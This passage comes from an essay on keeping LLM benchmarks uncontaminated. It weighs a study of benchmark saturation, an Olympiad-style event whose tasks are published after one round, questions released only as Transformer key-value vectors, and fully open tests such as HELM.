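Suppose that none of those four had been among the 29 saturated benchmarks, which is the best possible result for privacy. If privacy made no difference, the chance that four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated is

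(31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) = 0.065

So even that perfect result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues compared values of their saturation index, which contain more information than a count, but with four private benchmarks they could still have detected only a large effect.

The study suggests that developers gradually adapt to a fixed style of test even if they never see the questions. This is plausible, since a company can learn what a private test rewards from its scores and published examples. As evidence, 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those up to two years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a combined analysis. The study can't separate adaptation from real progress,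 because models have also had more time to improve at the older tasks.

Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. A perfectly sealed test still becomes saturated if all the leading models master the task, and a leak can make a test look less saturated. Suppose the top five models all score 90% on the company's 400 scenarios, so the index is 1. If one of them then trains on the scenarios and reaches 98%, the gap between first and fifth place grows and the index falls to 0.31. The test now looks more useful by this measure, even though the new leader's score is invalid.

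A better experiment would split one benchmark in half. An evaluator could assign source families to the halves at random, publish one half, lock the other, and test each new generation of models on both. If scores on the published half rose faster, secrecy would be protecting the locked half. Random assignment would make the halves about equally difficult at the start, so the age and subject of the test could not explain a growing gap.

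### Publishing everything after one event

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose keeping a test secret only until everyone has taken it. They base this on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose contestants know the rules in advance but not the problems.

1. Organisers publish the rules, including the allowed input, output, time and tools.
2. People outside the committee propose tasks. The simplest rule is that nobody who writes a task may enter a model in the same round.
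3. The committee selects and checks the tasks, encrypts them and publishes a hash of the encrypted file. Entrants don't even know what types of task to expect.
4. Entrants freeze their systems before any task becomes public.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same software and the same limits.
6. After scoring, they publish the tasks, the scoring code and the software that ran the test.

The last step lets outsiders find wrong answer keys and rescore the results. Cruz and Aji mention GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Faulty questions can hide a difference between two models that both score close to 100%. This example supports letting outsiders read the questions more than it supports running all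 models with the same software, which is what Cruz and Aji use it to argue for, because using the same software would not have corrected the questions.

Exposing the tasks to a hosted model also does less damage in the Olympiad, because the organisers intend to publish them anyway. A copy stored on a company's server can't spoil a later test. The organisers only have to finish testing every entry before anyone can use that copy to change a system.

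Hosted models remain harder to freeze, and the company hosting a model could send some requests to another system. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to detect unstable answers, but they acknowledge that a company's promise to keep to one version is not a technical guarantee. They would report hosted models separately from those the organisers run themselves.

The main drawback is that each event needs new tasks. Changes in difficulty then make scores from different years hard to compare. The company in the example has 20 locked sources and 10 in reserve, enough for one full event and a second event half as large. After that, it would need new incident reports for every test. An annual event would also come at the wrong time for a company that has to decide about a release in a particular week.

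Some tasks are never suitable for publication. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of security tests that could help an attacker, or partly redacting them, which would also limit what outsiders can check. They have not yet run an Olympiad, and one risk they list is that it may be difficult to recruit task authors for an unproven event.

### Questions that a model can answer but not learn from

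In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but developers can't use for training. They argue that private testing makes independent checks harder and that constantly replacing questions makes progress difficult to track.

Their proposal uses a difference between training and running a Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer it computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value. To begin an answer, it needs only these stored vectors and one more, the state of the last token just before the final layer. Ordinary training requires the tokens themselves, because the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The quantity that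 training minimises is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore publish the stored vectors for each question, with the answer in plain text, and keep the wording of the question secret.

These vectors work only with the model that produced them. The publisher would choose a widely used "anchor" model, and other developers would translate its vectors into a form their own models could use. One method calculates the translation from the two models' weights. A more ambitious method describes each vector by its similarity to a shared set of sample texts, typically 100 to 500. Translation is plausible because earlier researchers joined layers from separately trained models with little loss of performance. But a small translation error could grow over a long answer, and a low score might then reflect a poor translation instead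 of a weak model.

Storage is manageable with compression. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes, or 350 megabytes if the publisher keeps only 0.7% of them. If the company's 400 scenarios had 2,000 tokens each, they would need 400 gigabytes uncompressed or about 2.8 gigabytes compressed.

It is less certain that the questions would stay secret. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that attackers can reconstruct text from stored keys and values for an older type of Transformer, though much less successfully for newer types. Anyone who can run the anchor model might find it easier to load the published vectors and add an instruction to repeat the question. If the vectors contain enough information for the model to answer a question, they may well contain enough for it to recite much of the wording.

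A developer could also hold the vectors fixed and train the model to produce the published answers from them. Normal training software doesn't do this, but the format would not prevent it. Like encrypting public test files, the proposal is therefore more promising as protection against accidental training than against deliberate cheating.

Encoding would also prevent outsiders from reading the questions, even though they could run the test, so errors in the answer key would be about as hard to find as in a private set. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest comparing results on the original and encoded versions of existing benchmarks. This would show whether encoding changes the scores, but not whether the questions are good.

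The method is a poor fit for the office agent. The agent's input at its second step depends on its action at the first, so nobody can compute all the vectors in advance. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that conversations and agent tests would need a different approach, and that the method doesn't apply to non-Transformer models.

### Leaving the test open

Supporters of fully open tests would publish every question, answer key and scoring program, and deal with contamination by continually adding and changing questions. Researchers without connections to a custodian could then repeat a result, study individual failures and challenge the answers. Truong and colleagues use as their example HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, which publishes nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring programs.

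Making test questions public lets people find mistakes in them, but someone still has to look. SWE-bench Verified had been public since 2024 when OpenAI published its audit of the tasks in February 2026. FrontierMath's custodian announced errors in its mostly private problems three months later, a similar time after the benchmark's release. Two cases can't settle which approach finds errors faster, but they are a reason not to assume that public questions are carefully reviewed.

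The people who publish an open test cannot control who trains on it. Adding new questions helps only until they enter the next model's training data, and every change makes scores harder to compare. An open test is still useful for finding faults during development or comparing systems whose training data are known. It is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to release a model whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

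Some test material can't be made public. HELM withholds certain medical items to protect patients' privacy. The company's incident reports describe real employees and their mistakes, so the company would have to remove identifying details before publishing even its development scenarios.
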